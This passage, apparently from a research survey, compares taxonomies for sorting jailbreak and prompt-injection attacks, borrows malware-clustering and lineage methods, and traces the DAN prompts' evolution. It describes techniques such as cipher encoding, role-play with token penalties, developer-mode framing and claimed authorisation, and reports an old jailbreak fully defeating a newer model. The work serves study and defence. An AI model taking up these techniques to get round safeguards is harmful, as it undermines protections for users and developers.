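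Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, in *Jailbroken* (2023), sorted attacks by the flaw in training that they exploit. One flaw is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can set these aims against each other, for instance by dictating a cheerful opening for the answer. The other flaw is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can read something, such as a cipher, that its safety training never covered.

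This scheme is appealing because it suggests remedies. Safety training on enciphered requests, for example, might fix mismatched generalisation but would do little about competing objectives. However, attributing an attack to a flaw in training is a hypothesis about the model, which an analyst cannot confirm by reading the prompt. Experiments on activations could in principle test it, but their results so far conflict on whether different attacks share a mechanism.

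Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, replaced the single tree with a matrix of four kinds of target and six kinds of technique. They built it from 932 security studies and a taxonomy with 507 leaves. A matrix suits attacks better when the same technique works against several targets, since a tree would have to repeat it on several branches. Of the 507 leaves, 106 came from reasoning about possible threats rather than from observed attacks. MLCommons would have removed these because it requires a real example for every leaf. Keeping them makes sense for an audit of what tests have missed, but an analyst sorting real samples would have empty categories to maintain.

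Catalogues for security teams tend to be coarser. The MITRE ATLAS database has one entry for jailbreaks, *LLM Jailbreak*, and another for prompt injection, which it divides into direct and indirect. A summary hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, also lists related entries for crafting and obfuscating prompts. These entries let a team record that a jailbreak took place during an incident, but a role-play and a cipher would both fall under *LLM Jailbreak*.

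The security company HiddenLayer considers such catalogues too general to guide defences against particular prompts. Its *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* presents the company's own categories as a sub-tree that teams can attach to the existing entries, so they can add detail without changing the labels they already use in reports.

0DIN, a programme that pays people to report flaws in AI models, classifies jailbreaks at three levels, called category, strategy and technique. Its *Jailbreak Taxonomy* draws on an earlier study of why and how people attack language models, so it starts from attackers' own accounts of their methods. Attackers may be wrong about why a prompt worked, but they can describe intentions that are not clear from the text alone.

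### One attack in four schemes

Suppose an attacker asks a model to play a character in a story and writes the request itself in a cipher. The four schemes below would classify this attack differently.

| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Where the attack goes |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Dominant manipulation of the prompt | Overt carriers or encoding abuse, but not both |
| Seven families | All techniques in the dialogue | Impersonation and fiction; encoding and obfuscation |
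| PIAtlas | Parts of the text that the attacker changed | Scenario framing; obfuscation; instruction manipulation |
| *Jailbroken* | Flaw in the model's training | Probably competing objectives and mismatched generalisation |

PIAtlas counts any plain instruction as instruction manipulation, so nearly every attack gets that extra label. The seven families include no equivalent, and a request that uses no trick goes under "no technique".

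MLCommons requires analysts to choose an attack's dominant mechanism, which may not be clear from the prompt's text. An analyst could test the cipher and the story separately. If only the cipher works alone, encoding abuse is the better label. If neither works alone, the attack depends on the combination, and MLCommons has no family for it. The results could also differ between models, which would put the same prompt in different families.

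Small changes to the attack affect its label more in some schemes than in others. Replacing the cipher with a little-used language changes the label only at the lower levels of the seven-family taxonomy and PIAtlas, and not at all in *Jailbroken*. If the attacker drops the story and claims to need the answer for academic research, *Guarding the Guardrails* calls this benign context framing and keeps it in the impersonation family. PIAtlas moves the attack to a different category, because it classifies a fictional world as scenario framing but a claimed real-world purpose as social engineering.

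This disagreement affects the contest's main figure, that impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of the dialogues. Benign context framing appeared in 291 of them, 51 times alone and 240 times with other techniques, and many of those would count as social engineering under the PIAtlas rule. So would the claims of permission that Talos found in attackers' logs. Two analysts could therefore report very different shares of role-play from the same samples.

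### One label or several

Assigning each attack to a single family keeps the arithmetic simple. Every attack counts once, the families' shares add up to 100%, and a family's success rate excludes successes that belong to other families. Single labels suit a benchmark, where researchers write the attacks and can apply one technique at a time.

Attackers usually combine techniques. Among the 4,663 templates from sources other than LLMail-Inject that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the median template spans two classes and three techniques, and only 38% belong to a single class. Obfuscation appears in 252 templates but appears alone in only four. If each template could have only one label, an analyst would have to decide for the other 248 whether the obfuscation or what it was combined with mattered more.

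The 38% depends heavily on ASB, which repeats each of its five templates 400 times. Three of the five use only one class, so they account for about 1,200 of the roughly 1,790 single-class templates. Without ASB, about 22% of the templates would use only one class.

The definition of a technique matters just as much, because nearly every template counts as instruction manipulation. Only about 23% of the templates combine two or more of the other five classes. Most are a command with at most one additional trick, so a single label would lose much less information if an analyst ignored instruction manipulation. Combinations are still common enough that a scheme has to allow for them, but the median of two classes per template overstates how elaborate most of these attacks are.

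Giving attacks several labels does not by itself sort them into families. The 4,663 templates have 631 distinct combinations of labels, so treating each combination as a family would put an average of about seven templates in each. Adding a single command for emphasis would move an attack into a different family. Templates with the same combination can also come from different sources.

Malware analysts have met a similar problem and no longer rely on the family name alone. *AVClass2* (Sebastián and Caballero, 2020) describes a tagging tool tested on 42 million samples. The tool splits the labels that many antivirus engines give to one file into words, discards the uninformative words and merges different names for the same thing. It then sorts the remaining tags into four kinds: family, class (such as ransomware), behaviour and file properties. It adds any tags that these imply and ranks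 the tags by how many engines support them.

A sample can therefore have one likely family and any number of behaviours. If two families send spam, they share a tag but keep their separate names. An analyst can search for everything that sends spam, or for every member of one family, without rebuilding the taxonomy.

Jailbreak analysts could make the same separation. They would fill in the family field only if there was evidence of a common source, such as distinctive wording from a DAN prompt. The techniques would go in tags, and the target model and date would have their own fields. A role-play that someone invented independently of DAN would get the same technique tags as DAN but no family name. The hypothetical attack above would have tags for role-play and encoding, and its family would stay blank until someone found another attack from the same source. Analysts would not have to choose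 between shared origin and shared method, because each has its own field.

0DIN's *Taxonomies Tab* already works partly this way. A report there can carry one or more sets of category, strategy and technique, so the labels can cover each part of a mixed attack. But because the sets describe methods, a separate record would still have to show which reports came from the same template.

AVClass2 relies on independent labels from dozens of antivirus engines that scan the same file, and agreement among them gives some indication of which tags to trust. A jailbreak usually has labels from only one research group, in that group's vocabulary. Damianakis and Psounis's comparison of 44 schemes could help analysts translate between vocabularies, but it matches categories, not individual attacks. Analysts could collect votes as AVClass2 does only if several groups labeled the same samples.

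## Checking that the groups hold up

A clustering program returns groups even when the samples have no natural divisions, and a person can write a clear definition for a meaningless group. Analysts therefore need to check a grouping before they rely on it. Malware researchers usually compare it with reference labels, which are family names they have some reason to trust. Those names are often unreliable, and labels for jailbreaks are even harder to verify.

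### Scoring a grouping against reference labels

Many studies report precision and recall, the two scores that Bayer and colleagues used for their sandbox groups. In 2010, Li, Liu and colleagues, in *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering*, set out the definitions. If a program sorts *m* samples into clusters *C₁, C₂, …* and the reference labels sort them into families *D₁, D₂, …*, then

*precision = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Cᵢ ∩ Dⱼ|*

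*recall = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ |Cᵢ ∩ Dⱼ|*

Precision falls when a cluster mixes families. To calculate it, an analyst counts the samples in each cluster that belong to its most common family, adds up these counts and divides by the number of samples. Recall falls when the program splits a family across clusters. To calculate it, the analyst counts the members of each family that are in the cluster holding the most of them, then adds up and divides in the same way.

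Suppose a program clusters ten samples, six from family A and four from family B. If it puts all of A and one member of B in one cluster, and the other three members of B in another, precision and recall are both (6 + 3)/10 = 0.9. If it puts every sample in its own cluster, precision is 1.0, because a cluster of one sample cannot mix families, but recall is only (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. If it puts all ten in one cluster, precision is 6/10 = 0.6 and recall is (6 + 4)/10 = 1.0. A useless grouping can get a perfect score on either measure, so an analyst has to report both.

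Researchers often combine them into one number, the F-measure:

*F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

The three groupings score 0.9, 0.33 and 0.75. The third score is worryingly high for a program that put every sample in one cluster. If nine samples belonged to family A and one to family B, the same method would score 0.95.

### Where malware labels come from

Researchers usually take reference labels from antivirus products, which often disagree. *Automated Classification and Analysis of Internet Malware* (Bailey et al., 2007) found that products failed to detect or label between 20% and 62% of the samples, according to Campus Technology's *U Michigan Team Recommends Anti-Virus Overhaul* (2007). *Finding Non-trivial Malware Naming Inconsistencies* (Maggi, Salvaneschi and Zanero, 2011) compared four companies' names for 98,798 samples and found conflicts that can't be spotted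 from the names alone. Analysts can list two names for the same family, such as Zeus and Zbot, as equivalent, but a list doesn't help if one company has a single name for samples that another divides among three families.

AVClass, the predecessor of the tagging tool AVClass2, takes a vote among the products. *AVCLASS* (Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a file with labels from ten products. AVClass dropped one label because it was a copy of another. It also removed words that many families share, such as "adware". This left three votes for Solimba, two for Firseria and two for Outbrowse. In a large collection of other files, the name Solimba nearly always appeared with Firseria. AVClass therefore treated them as one family, and Firseria won by five votes to two.

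On five datasets with known families, AVClass had F-measures from 0.62 to 0.94. The details show how much such scores depend on the reference labels:

- The highest score was on a dataset whose own labels came from antivirus products, so the test partly compared those products with themselves.
- The lowest was on a dataset in which one family made up 59% of the samples. AVClass had probably missed a second name for that family, and adding it by hand raised the score by 18 points.
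- On a third dataset, the reference labels separated six versions of a family that antivirus products give a single name. Merging the six raised the score from 0.80 to 0.93, although AVClass had grouped the samples exactly as before.

Two jailbreak taxonomies that divide the same techniques more or less finely would also appear to disagree, even if neither contained a mistake.

According to *ClarAVy* (2025), every earlier labelling tool it surveyed makes serious mistakes in at least one step, such as picking out the family name or recognising equivalent names. One of these tools, TagClass, uses the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates each labeller's reliability from the pattern of agreement and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. This can reduce the effect of a careless labeller, but it doesn't correct an error that most labellers share.

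*MOTIF* (2021) describes a dataset that takes its family labels from experts' published analyses of the malware instead of from voting. This makes the dataset small, with only 3,095 samples from 454 families, or about seven per family. By comparison, Sebastián and colleagues ran AVClass on 7.25 million samples, though it found no family name for 19% of them.

### Easy samples and uneven families

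To get trustworthy labels, researchers often keep only the samples on which several antivirus products agree. When Bayer and colleagues tested their sandbox method this way, they kept 2,658 of 14,212 samples. Li and colleagues suspected that these samples were easy to group, so they tried three plagiarism detectors on them. Such detectors look for copied software by comparing the calls that programs make as they run. Although the detectors were not designed to handle disguised malware, their F-measures were between 0.94 and 0.96, compared with 0.956 for Bayer and colleagues' method.

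Li and colleagues assembled another 1,114 samples on which four antivirus products agreed. The malware method scored 0.63 on these, and two of the plagiarism detectors scored 0.61. If agreement always selected easy samples, at least one method should have done well, so Li and colleagues consider it unresolved whether agreement selects easy samples. They had also recorded some of the behaviour in a different sandbox, which makes the two tests harder to compare.

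Family size explains part of the difference. In the original test set, two families made up 48.5% and 27% of the samples, while the largest family in the new set had only 14%. Putting every sample in a single cluster would score an F-measure of 0.65 on the original set and 0.25 on the new one. When Li and colleagues cut the original set's two largest families to 200 samples each, the malware method's score fell from 0.956 to 0.815.

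They illustrate the effect with eight samples. If the families have seven members and one, any division into clusters of seven and one has a precision of at least 7/8, even a random one. If the families have four members each, 36 of the 70 ways to choose four samples for one cluster give a precision of 4/8. Jailbreak collections can be at least as uneven as the first case, so an analyst should report the result alongside the score for putting every sample in one cluster.

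### Measuring agreement between annotators

A jailbreak's label usually records how somebody read the text, and there is no code that could settle a disagreement about it. Researchers can at least check whether different people give the same text the same label.

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

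Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 prompts uses role-play, and each answers yes half the time. If they answered at random, they would agree on about 50 prompts. If they actually agree on 80, then *κ* = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The same 80% agreement can be no better than chance if one answer is very common. If each person answers yes 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.11.

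Damianakis and Psounis compared their language model's labels for PIAtlas with the first author's on 300 templates and got an F score of 0.97 for the six classes. The score is not corrected for chance, which matters because nearly every template in PIAtlas counts as instruction manipulation. If every attack in a collection belonged to instruction manipulation and one other class, a labeller who wrote "instruction manipulation" on everything would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F score of 0.67 without reading any of the attacks. The actual result is much better than that, but a separate kappa for each class would show how well the labels agree on the less common ones.

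Basic kappa also assumes that each item has one label, which suits a scheme such as MLCommons's, with its one-leaf rule. When attacks can have several labels, researchers can compute kappa for each technique separately or measure the overlap between annotators' sets of labels. The precision and recall used for clusters also assume that every sample belongs to one family.

### When models agree with each other but not with people

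Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain and colleagues had six small open models sort 125 harmful requests into 14 types of cyberattack and kept the majority label for each. These types describe the attacker's goal, not the jailbreak technique, but the study is one of the few to compare models' labels with each other and with people's.

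They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two annotators. Kappa was 0.053 overall, barely above chance, but between 0.37 and 0.80 within individual categories. They calculated it from whether each vote matched the majority label, whereas the usual test compares the categories that annotators chose. This makes the gap between the overall and individual figures hard to interpret.

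Two human experts then labelled 300 prompts and agreed on 72.6% of them. The models' majority label matched one expert 54.2% of the time and the other 64.8%. Where the experts agreed with each other, it matched them 71.1% of the time. The results varied greatly by category:

| Category | Kappa among models | Experts agreed with each other | Models matched the experts' shared label |
|---|---|---|---|
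| Data exfiltration | 0.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 0.37 | 55.6% | 88.0% |
| Exploit kit delivery | 0.48 | 86.7% | 35.9% |
| Remote code execution | 0.65 | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| USB-based attack | 0.65 | 97.2% | 0% |

The models agreed with each other least about malware, but their labels there usually matched the experts'. They agreed much more about USB-based attacks, and the experts agreed almost completely, but the models' label never matched the experts'. Agreement among models is therefore not enough to show that a category's labels are correct.

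The USB result is probably based on very few requests. Each request appears in 912 prompts, one for each jailbreak strategy, and the totals imply that no model put more than two requests in this category. One or two mislabelled requests could therefore explain all the mismatches. The exact zero might also be a clerical error, and Hossain and colleagues do not explain it. The highest kappas, 0.80 for both backdoor implantation and password cracking, are no more reliable. Each is apparently based on a single request that five of the six models labelled the same way.

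Hossain and colleagues conclude that when models are unanimous, they can reliably substitute for expert judgement. But the 71.1% match rate covers prompts on which the experts agreed, whether or not the models were unanimous. Half of the 300 prompts had at least five matching votes from the models, and the other half had only three. Comparing the match rates in the two halves would have tested the claim.

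The six models were not fully independent, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. Two shared a Llama base model and two came from Mistral, so they may have learned the same mistakes. AVClass can drop a copied antivirus label because companies format their labels differently and rarely produce identical ones by accident. Language models choosing from a fixed list give identical answers whether they are right or share a mistake, so an analyst cannot remove duplicates the same way.

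### Disagreements about techniques

Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 2,485 successful prompt injections from AUTOPI and the attack systems they compared it with. The model labelled each text in three separate calls, and a label counted if at least two calls gave it. The average overlap between two calls' labels was 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques, where 1 means identical sets. Analysts can therefore rely more on the broad categories than on the fine ones.

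One text was just the attacker's request, with no trick around it. All three calls labelled it a plain command, but they disagreed on which of two sub-techniques it was. Disagreements like this suggest that the boundary between the sub-techniques is unclear. Analysts could merge the two or write a rule to separate them.

Because the three annotators were the same model, their agreement measures consistency more than accuracy. In a pilot on 64 texts, calls with different settings disagreed about 120 labels. One of the two researchers settled these without knowing which call had given which answer. A single call had an F score of 0.95 for classes and 0.89 for techniques against the resulting reference labels. This check could not catch errors that all the calls made.

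AUTOPI also records the sub-technique its generator was meant to use, so people can compare each label with the intended one, which is rarely possible with collected jailbreaks. Of 132 successful attacks from one test, 85% received the intended class, 78% the intended technique and 73% the intended sub-technique. A mismatch could mean that the label was wrong or that the generator didn't follow its instructions, and people could read the mismatched texts to find out which.

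Missing labels can also distort the results. The provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the labelling calls, and 119 texts were left out because fewer than two of their calls succeeded. The exclusions affected some attack systems much more than others, removing 10% of one system's successes in the main test. An analyst who labels jailbreaks with a commercial model should therefore check whether its safety filter blocks certain families.

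The labels that record whether an attack succeeded also need checking. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple and colleagues report that model judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe, while human raters agreed with each other more than expected. If an analyst groups attacks by the models they defeat, a judge with this bias will count some failed attacks as successes.

### Tests that need no true labels

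An analyst without trustworthy labels can still test whether a grouping survives small changes, and many groupings do not. Hu and Shin point out in *DUET* that different clustering algorithms, or repeated runs of one algorithm, can sort the same malware in contradictory ways. They combine several groupings into one so that the result depends less on any single run.

An analyst can measure stability by repeatedly drawing a random 80% of the samples and clustering them. The analyst then compares two runs by computing precision and recall as before, using one run as the reference labels and counting only the samples that appear in both. Families that keep the same members across most runs are more credible than those that break up whenever a few samples are missing.

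Li and colleagues represented every sample as a point, moved each point a random distance up to a fixed limit to change the distances between samples, and clustered again. The groups changed more quickly in the dataset with evenly sized families than in the one with two very large families. A few large groups can therefore make a result look stable for the same reason they make its F-measure look good.

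Near-duplicates can also inflate stability in jailbreak collections. A random 80% of the ASB benchmark, for example, will contain hundreds of copies of each of its five templates, so those groups will reappear every time. Drawing whole templates at random, or leaving out one source at a time, is a better test. Leaving out sources would also help show whether a group depends on one benchmark's style. A stable group can still be wrong, though, as the crashing programs in Bayer and colleagues' study would probably end up together in every run.

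Another option is to compare the groups with a measure that played no part in making them. AUTOPI uses PIAtlas both to write attacks and to count how many techniques they cover, so a high count might show only that the taxonomy agrees with itself. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also measured the average distance between the attacks' embeddings, after replacing the attacker's goal with placeholders. They compared equal samples of 98 successes from each system:

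| Attack system | Techniques found | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, full version | 22.9 | 0.47 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 |
| CtH | 16.5 | 0.32 |
| One fixed template | 5.0 | 0.00 |

The two measures broadly agree, but AutoDojo's attacks use more techniques than CtH's and yet read more alike. A second encoder put PIMiner ahead of AUTOPI. The measures can differ because a single text that combines five techniques, like the fixed template, adds five to the technique count but no variety in wording. The embeddings support the claim that AUTOPI's attacks are varied, but they cannot confirm that PIAtlas's boundaries are in the right places.

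The most useful test is whether the groups help with a task that played no part in forming them. If families are meant to save work, an analyst could try a few attacks from each family on a new model and use the results to predict which of the others will succeed. Groups based on wording might predict this poorly, because near-identical templates, such as the two that ask for an encyclopedia article, can have very different success rates.

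Such a test needs a comparison, because even arbitrary groups can appear to help. The analyst should repeat the predictions with random groups of the same sizes, and with a simple rule that uses only each attack's success rate on older models. For example, repeating the GPT-5 test in *Guarding the Guardrails* with a different, equally long list of techniques would have helped show whether the seven families themselves made the difference.

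## Working out which attacks descend from which

A lineage records which attacks people made from which earlier ones, which sorting attacks into families does not show. It can show what attackers changed after a defence improved, and whether a technique spread by copying or several people thought of it independently.

*Artificial Intelligence Based Malware Analysis* (Pfeffer, Ruttenberg and colleagues, 2017) compares source code to genes and a program's behaviour to the traits genes produce. Malware authors pass on code, and the behaviour follows from it. In the paper's system, lineages can branch, merge and have several starting points.

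### Inferring lineage from code

The method in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, by Ul Haq and colleagues, has three stages. The first merges packed copies into versions by comparing their functions, so each version is a single point in the graph. Earlier methods gave every file its own point, so the 131 samples of the Picsys family would have made 131 points instead of three.

The second stage arranges the versions in a tree. For each version, the algorithm adds its number of functions to its average distance from the other versions, and the version with the lowest total becomes the root. This relies on a rule of thumb from software engineering that programs tend to grow. The algorithm then repeatedly takes the remaining version that shares the most functions with a version already in the tree, and attaches it to that version. It ignores collection dates, because an analyst may receive a late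 version before an early one.

The third stage looks for versions with more than one parent, which arise when programmers merge two branches. If *F(v)* is the set of functions in version *v* and *p* is its parent in the tree, the functions that *v* did not get from *p* are

*N(v) = F(v) − F(p)*

The algorithm searches for these functions in versions that are neither ancestors nor descendants of *v*. Any such version with more than three of these functions becomes a second parent of *v*. The algorithm also removes any link between versions with no functions in common, which leaves separate lines of development with their own roots.

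### Tests on programs with a known history

Analysts rarely know the true history of a malware family, so Ul Haq and colleagues first tested the method on 631 releases of 13 open-source Windows programs. They knew the correct order of the releases from the version numbers. The method averaged 95% on a score for how well a graph reproduces that order. An older method, iLine, averaged 93% when it assumed a straight line of development and 84% when it allowed for branches and merges.

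Eleven of these programs developed in one straight line and another in two, and the method averaged 98% on these 12. On Notepad++, the only program with branches and merges, it scored 64%, lower than either form of iLine. It also added false second parents in six of the other 12 programs, none of which had ever merged a branch. The test therefore provides much more evidence about linear histories than about those with branches and merges.

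The most common error was to put neighbouring releases in the wrong order. A release sometimes shared more with the release two versions later than with the next one, so the graph for PuTTYgen went from version 0.58 to 0.60 and then back to 0.59. For two programs, the algorithm chose the second-oldest release as the root. Packing was tested only on PuTTY. Each release was packed with a randomly chosen packer, and the algorithm produced the same graph as before.

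The ten malware families had 293 versions between them. Allaple, Loring and Picsys developed in straight lines, while Klez, Urelas and VtFlooder had merges. The other four had a few branches or several separate lines. Nobody can check these graphs against a true history, and the rule about growth could cause errors. The root of the Picsys graph represents five samples with 16 functions, while the next version has the same 16 and 351 more. Five Picsys samples also showed no sign of packing. If they are the same five, they may be an early version from before the malware was packed, or they may be files that failed to release their code when they ran. The algorithm would treat a damaged sample as an ancestor because it appears to have few functions.

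Missing versions can also hide the relationship between two programs. *Computer activity learning from system call time series* (Hastings and Mainieri, 2017) compared releases of the Firefox and Chrome web browsers by the system calls they made. Firefox 17 had a similarity score of 312 with version 20 but only 74 with version 44. Versions 3 and 44 scored 25, and every version of Firefox scored below 30 against every version of Chrome. An analyst who had only the oldest and newest Firefox would have no reason to think they were related. Replacing one large component can have the same effect. Chrome 12, 17 and 21 averaged 64 with one another but 19 with version 35, which had a new engine for displaying web pages.

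### Leaked source code and tangled families

*The tangled genealogy of IoT malware* (Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the lineage of malware for internet-connected devices from more than 93,000 samples that VirusTotal received over three and a half years. Cozzi's doctoral thesis, *Binary Analysis for Linux and IoT Malware* (2020), describes the work in more detail.

The team first tried to cluster samples by 146 features of their files and their behaviour in a sandbox. This did not separate variants, because most versions of Mirai contact a server, scan for devices and attack in much the same way. Unrelated programs could also look alike if they stopped immediately with an error. The team then compared code instead, which was practical because this kind of malware is rarely packed.

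They measured how similar two samples were by counting the functions that matched well enough. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so they used a search method that compared each new sample with only about 244 others. They then drew a minimum spanning tree, which joins all the samples using the links with the smallest total difference. The tree contains no loops, so it leaves out merges.

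Its links also have no direction. Linux program files do not record a compilation date, so the team dated variants by their first appearance on VirusTotal or in online discussions. Malware can circulate for a long time before it appears in either. Cozzi considers detecting the changes between samples more important than establishing which came first.

Leaked source code had made the families harder to tell apart. Gafgyt (the family that includes Bashlite) and Tsunami shared 189 functions, Gafgyt and Mirai shared 115, and Mirai and Tsunami shared 63. Capsaicin, a variant of Tsunami, used Mirai's code for choosing random internet addresses. Another Tsunami variant contained so many of Mirai's utility functions that antivirus products labelled some of its samples as Gafgyt. The team looked for samples whose neighbours in the tree had a different family name, and found 62 that probably had the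 wrong label and 56 with no agreed label.

The leaks also helped the researchers, who identified over 2,000 possible variants from function names and confirmed 240 of them against source code they found online. About half of all samples matched some of this code, but only 740 matched a program in full, so most authors had evidently changed what they copied.

More recent work combines this kind of code comparison with language models. *Tracking the IoT botnets bloodline code footprints dont lie* describes a system that finds related variants by computing embeddings of their functions. There are now too many variants for analysts to compare by hand.

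### The history of the DAN prompts

The DAN role-play has one of the best-documented histories of any jailbreak. According to dot.LA, a 22-year-old student posted the first version on Reddit in December 2022. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* describes what followed. On 16 December another user posted DAN 2.0 to patch problems with the original. Users then noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character, and they released more patches, including DAN 2.5. DAN 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023. The language became harsher with each patch.

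DAN 5.0, from 4 February, added a system of penalties. ChatGPT started with 35 tokens, lost four whenever it answered out of character and would supposedly die if it ran out. Vice reports that users posted DAN 6.0 and a shortened version known as Simple DAN on 7 February. DAN 10.0, which *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) reprints, kept a token system and also required two answers to each question, one ordinary and one in character.

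Shen and colleagues found no new prompts from their "Basic" community of DAN variants after October 2023, but researchers still use the old texts. The examples in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) include DAN, several other prompts that mention it, and a prompt that invokes a developer mode. The developer-mode prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 contain a sentence dating the end of ChatGPT's knowledge to the middle of 2021. The corresponding sentence in the 2026 example gives the year as 2024, so somebody has updated it.

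Even for DAN, the recorded dates are unreliable. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) gives 25 February as the creation date of DAN 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6, but DAN 5.0 had appeared on Reddit three weeks earlier. Someone probably uploaded all three to a collection on 25 February. The earliest "Basic" prompt that Shen and colleagues found dates from 8 January, several weeks after the original DAN. Secrecy can cause longer delays. Prompts from the community they call "Anarchy" took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because members had asked one another not to share them in public.

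The same 2023 study tested four versions of DAN with 200 attempts each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, 7.0 succeeded 196 times, 8.6 succeeded 197 times and 9.0 succeeded every time. The researchers attribute the weaker results of older versions to OpenAI's efforts to block them, so DAN 5.0 may have worked just as well when it was new. An analyst therefore cannot infer the order in which prompts were written from how well they work today.

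Growth in length is a better guide, though not a reliable one. Jailbreak prompts became longer on average during 2023, as Ul Haq and colleagues' method would assume. But Simple DAN came after the longer DAN 5.0, so an algorithm based on that assumption might mistake Simple DAN for an ancestor.

### When a tree drops a parent

Prompts are easy to combine, which causes trouble for any method that allows only one parent. Suppose an analyst has four templates made from parts *a* to *d*, where a part might be a role, a system of penalties or a required format:

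- January: V1 = {a, b}
- February: V2 = {a, b, c}
- March: V3 = {a, b, d}
- April: V4 = {a, b, c, d}

The analyst measures distance by counting the parts that one template has and the other lacks. V2 and V3 are each one change away from V1, so both go under it. V4 is two changes from V1 but only one from V2 and one from V3. A tree allows V4 only one parent, and the total is three changes with either V2 or V3, so the analyst can't use distance to choose between them. If the analyst chooses V2, the tree implies that V4's author added *d* without using V3. A network can keep both links and show V4 as a recombination of V2 and V3.

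Dates are necessary even in this small case. V2, V3 and V4 each share two parts with V1, so an algorithm that counted only shared parts might attach V4 to V1 first. It would then place V2 and V3 below V4, because each shares three parts with V4, as if someone had shortened V4 in two different ways. The dates rule this out if they are correct.

The third stage of Ul Haq and colleagues' method could in principle recover the missing parent. With V2 as the parent, *N(V4)* = {d}, and V3 contains *d*. However, their rule requires more than three shared functions, and a prompt may not have that many parts. An analyst could lower the threshold to one, but then any earlier template containing *d* might become a parent. Even with the higher threshold, the method produced false merges in ordinary software.

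DAN 10.0 may be an example of recombination. Its token system resembles the one in DAN 5.0, and its request for two replies, one ordinary and one contrary, also appears in prompts from a separate community that Shen and colleagues named "Opposite". The request for two replies could have come from that community, or someone writing a version of DAN could have thought of it independently.

### Copying or independent invention

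To test whether V4's author took *d* from V3, an analyst must look for details that two people would be unlikely to choose separately. Mistakes are especially useful because a writer has no reason to make the same one on purpose. Scholars use shared mistakes in the same way to work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which.

The way people shared DAN 5.0 created such mistakes. Its author posted it as an image, and The Grugq (2023), a security researcher, used text-recognition software to turn it back into text. The resulting copy spells "AI" with a lower-case L instead of a capital I. The two look almost identical on screen, so people who pasted this version would probably pass on the error without noticing. An analyst should search for errors like this before normalising the text.

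Arbitrary details can serve the same purpose. DAN 10.0 illustrates its format with a false statement that Brazil won the 2022 football World Cup. Two writers might independently use the World Cup, but they would be less likely to give the same wrong answer at the same point in the prompt. The password lists that Liu and Wang used to tell Mirai variants apart are also hard to reproduce by chance. Small differences can then separate the branches. The most typical prompt in the "Basic" community and DAN 5.0 both deduct tokens when ChatGPT refuses, which suggests that they are related. The "Basic" prompt starts with ten tokens and deducts five, whereas DAN 5.0 starts with 35 and deducts four, so a prompt with either pair of numbers probably comes from that branch.

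Analysts comparing prompts have to leave out common phrases, since many unrelated prompts contain them. Malware analysts have a similar problem with standard libraries, the ready-made code that most programs include. About 94% of the samples in Cozzi's thesis contained a copy of their libraries, so two programs could have seemed closely related just because they shared a library. The team removed this code before comparing samples. For prompts, an analyst could give less weight to phrases that appear in many communities.

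Even a rare mistake shared by two prompts does not show who copied whom, because both authors may have used a third prompt. Dates help, as do edits that make sense in only one direction. A developer-mode prompt that gives 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff is probably later than one that gives 2021. The best evidence is an author's own statement, as in the Reddit posts that presented new versions of DAN as patches. Version numbers are less reliable because anyone can call a new prompt DAN 11.

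If two prompts share a method but no distinctive wording, an analyst should record the connection as unknown, not as independent invention. Independent invention is easier to establish if an author describes writing the attack from scratch, or if the earlier prompt was still private when the later one was written.

### Old attacks on new models

An attack can also keep working on a later model without changing. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. Without modification, it succeeded 100% of the time in every area they tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Using it took about 15 minutes of effort.

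A lineage of prompts would still show this attack as a single version, and only a record of its targets would show that it had reached a new model. An attack can stay in use without new variants, because people have no need to alter a prompt that still works. DAN changed quickly while OpenAI kept blocking it, so the number of versions may reflect defenders' efforts as much as attackers' creativity.

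DeepSeek released V4-Pro's weights, so the jailbreak will keep working on the copies people already have, whatever safeguards DeepSeek adds later. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Both resisted every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. The DeepSeek result shows that an old attack can work on a new model, but one prompt and one developer are not enough to show how often this happens.

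The jailbreak prompt describes the model as being in a developer's test mode without restrictions. Shen and colleagues had found prompts based on a developer mode in February 2023, so this one may descend from them, or its author may have had the idea independently. The description in *Security Stress Test* is not enough to tell. Struppek and colleagues also used an attack that invents a user with special authorisation, and they estimate an attacker would need about 45 minutes to develop it. With so little work involved, many people could plausibly arrive at the same technique on their own.

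### The lineage of attack algorithms

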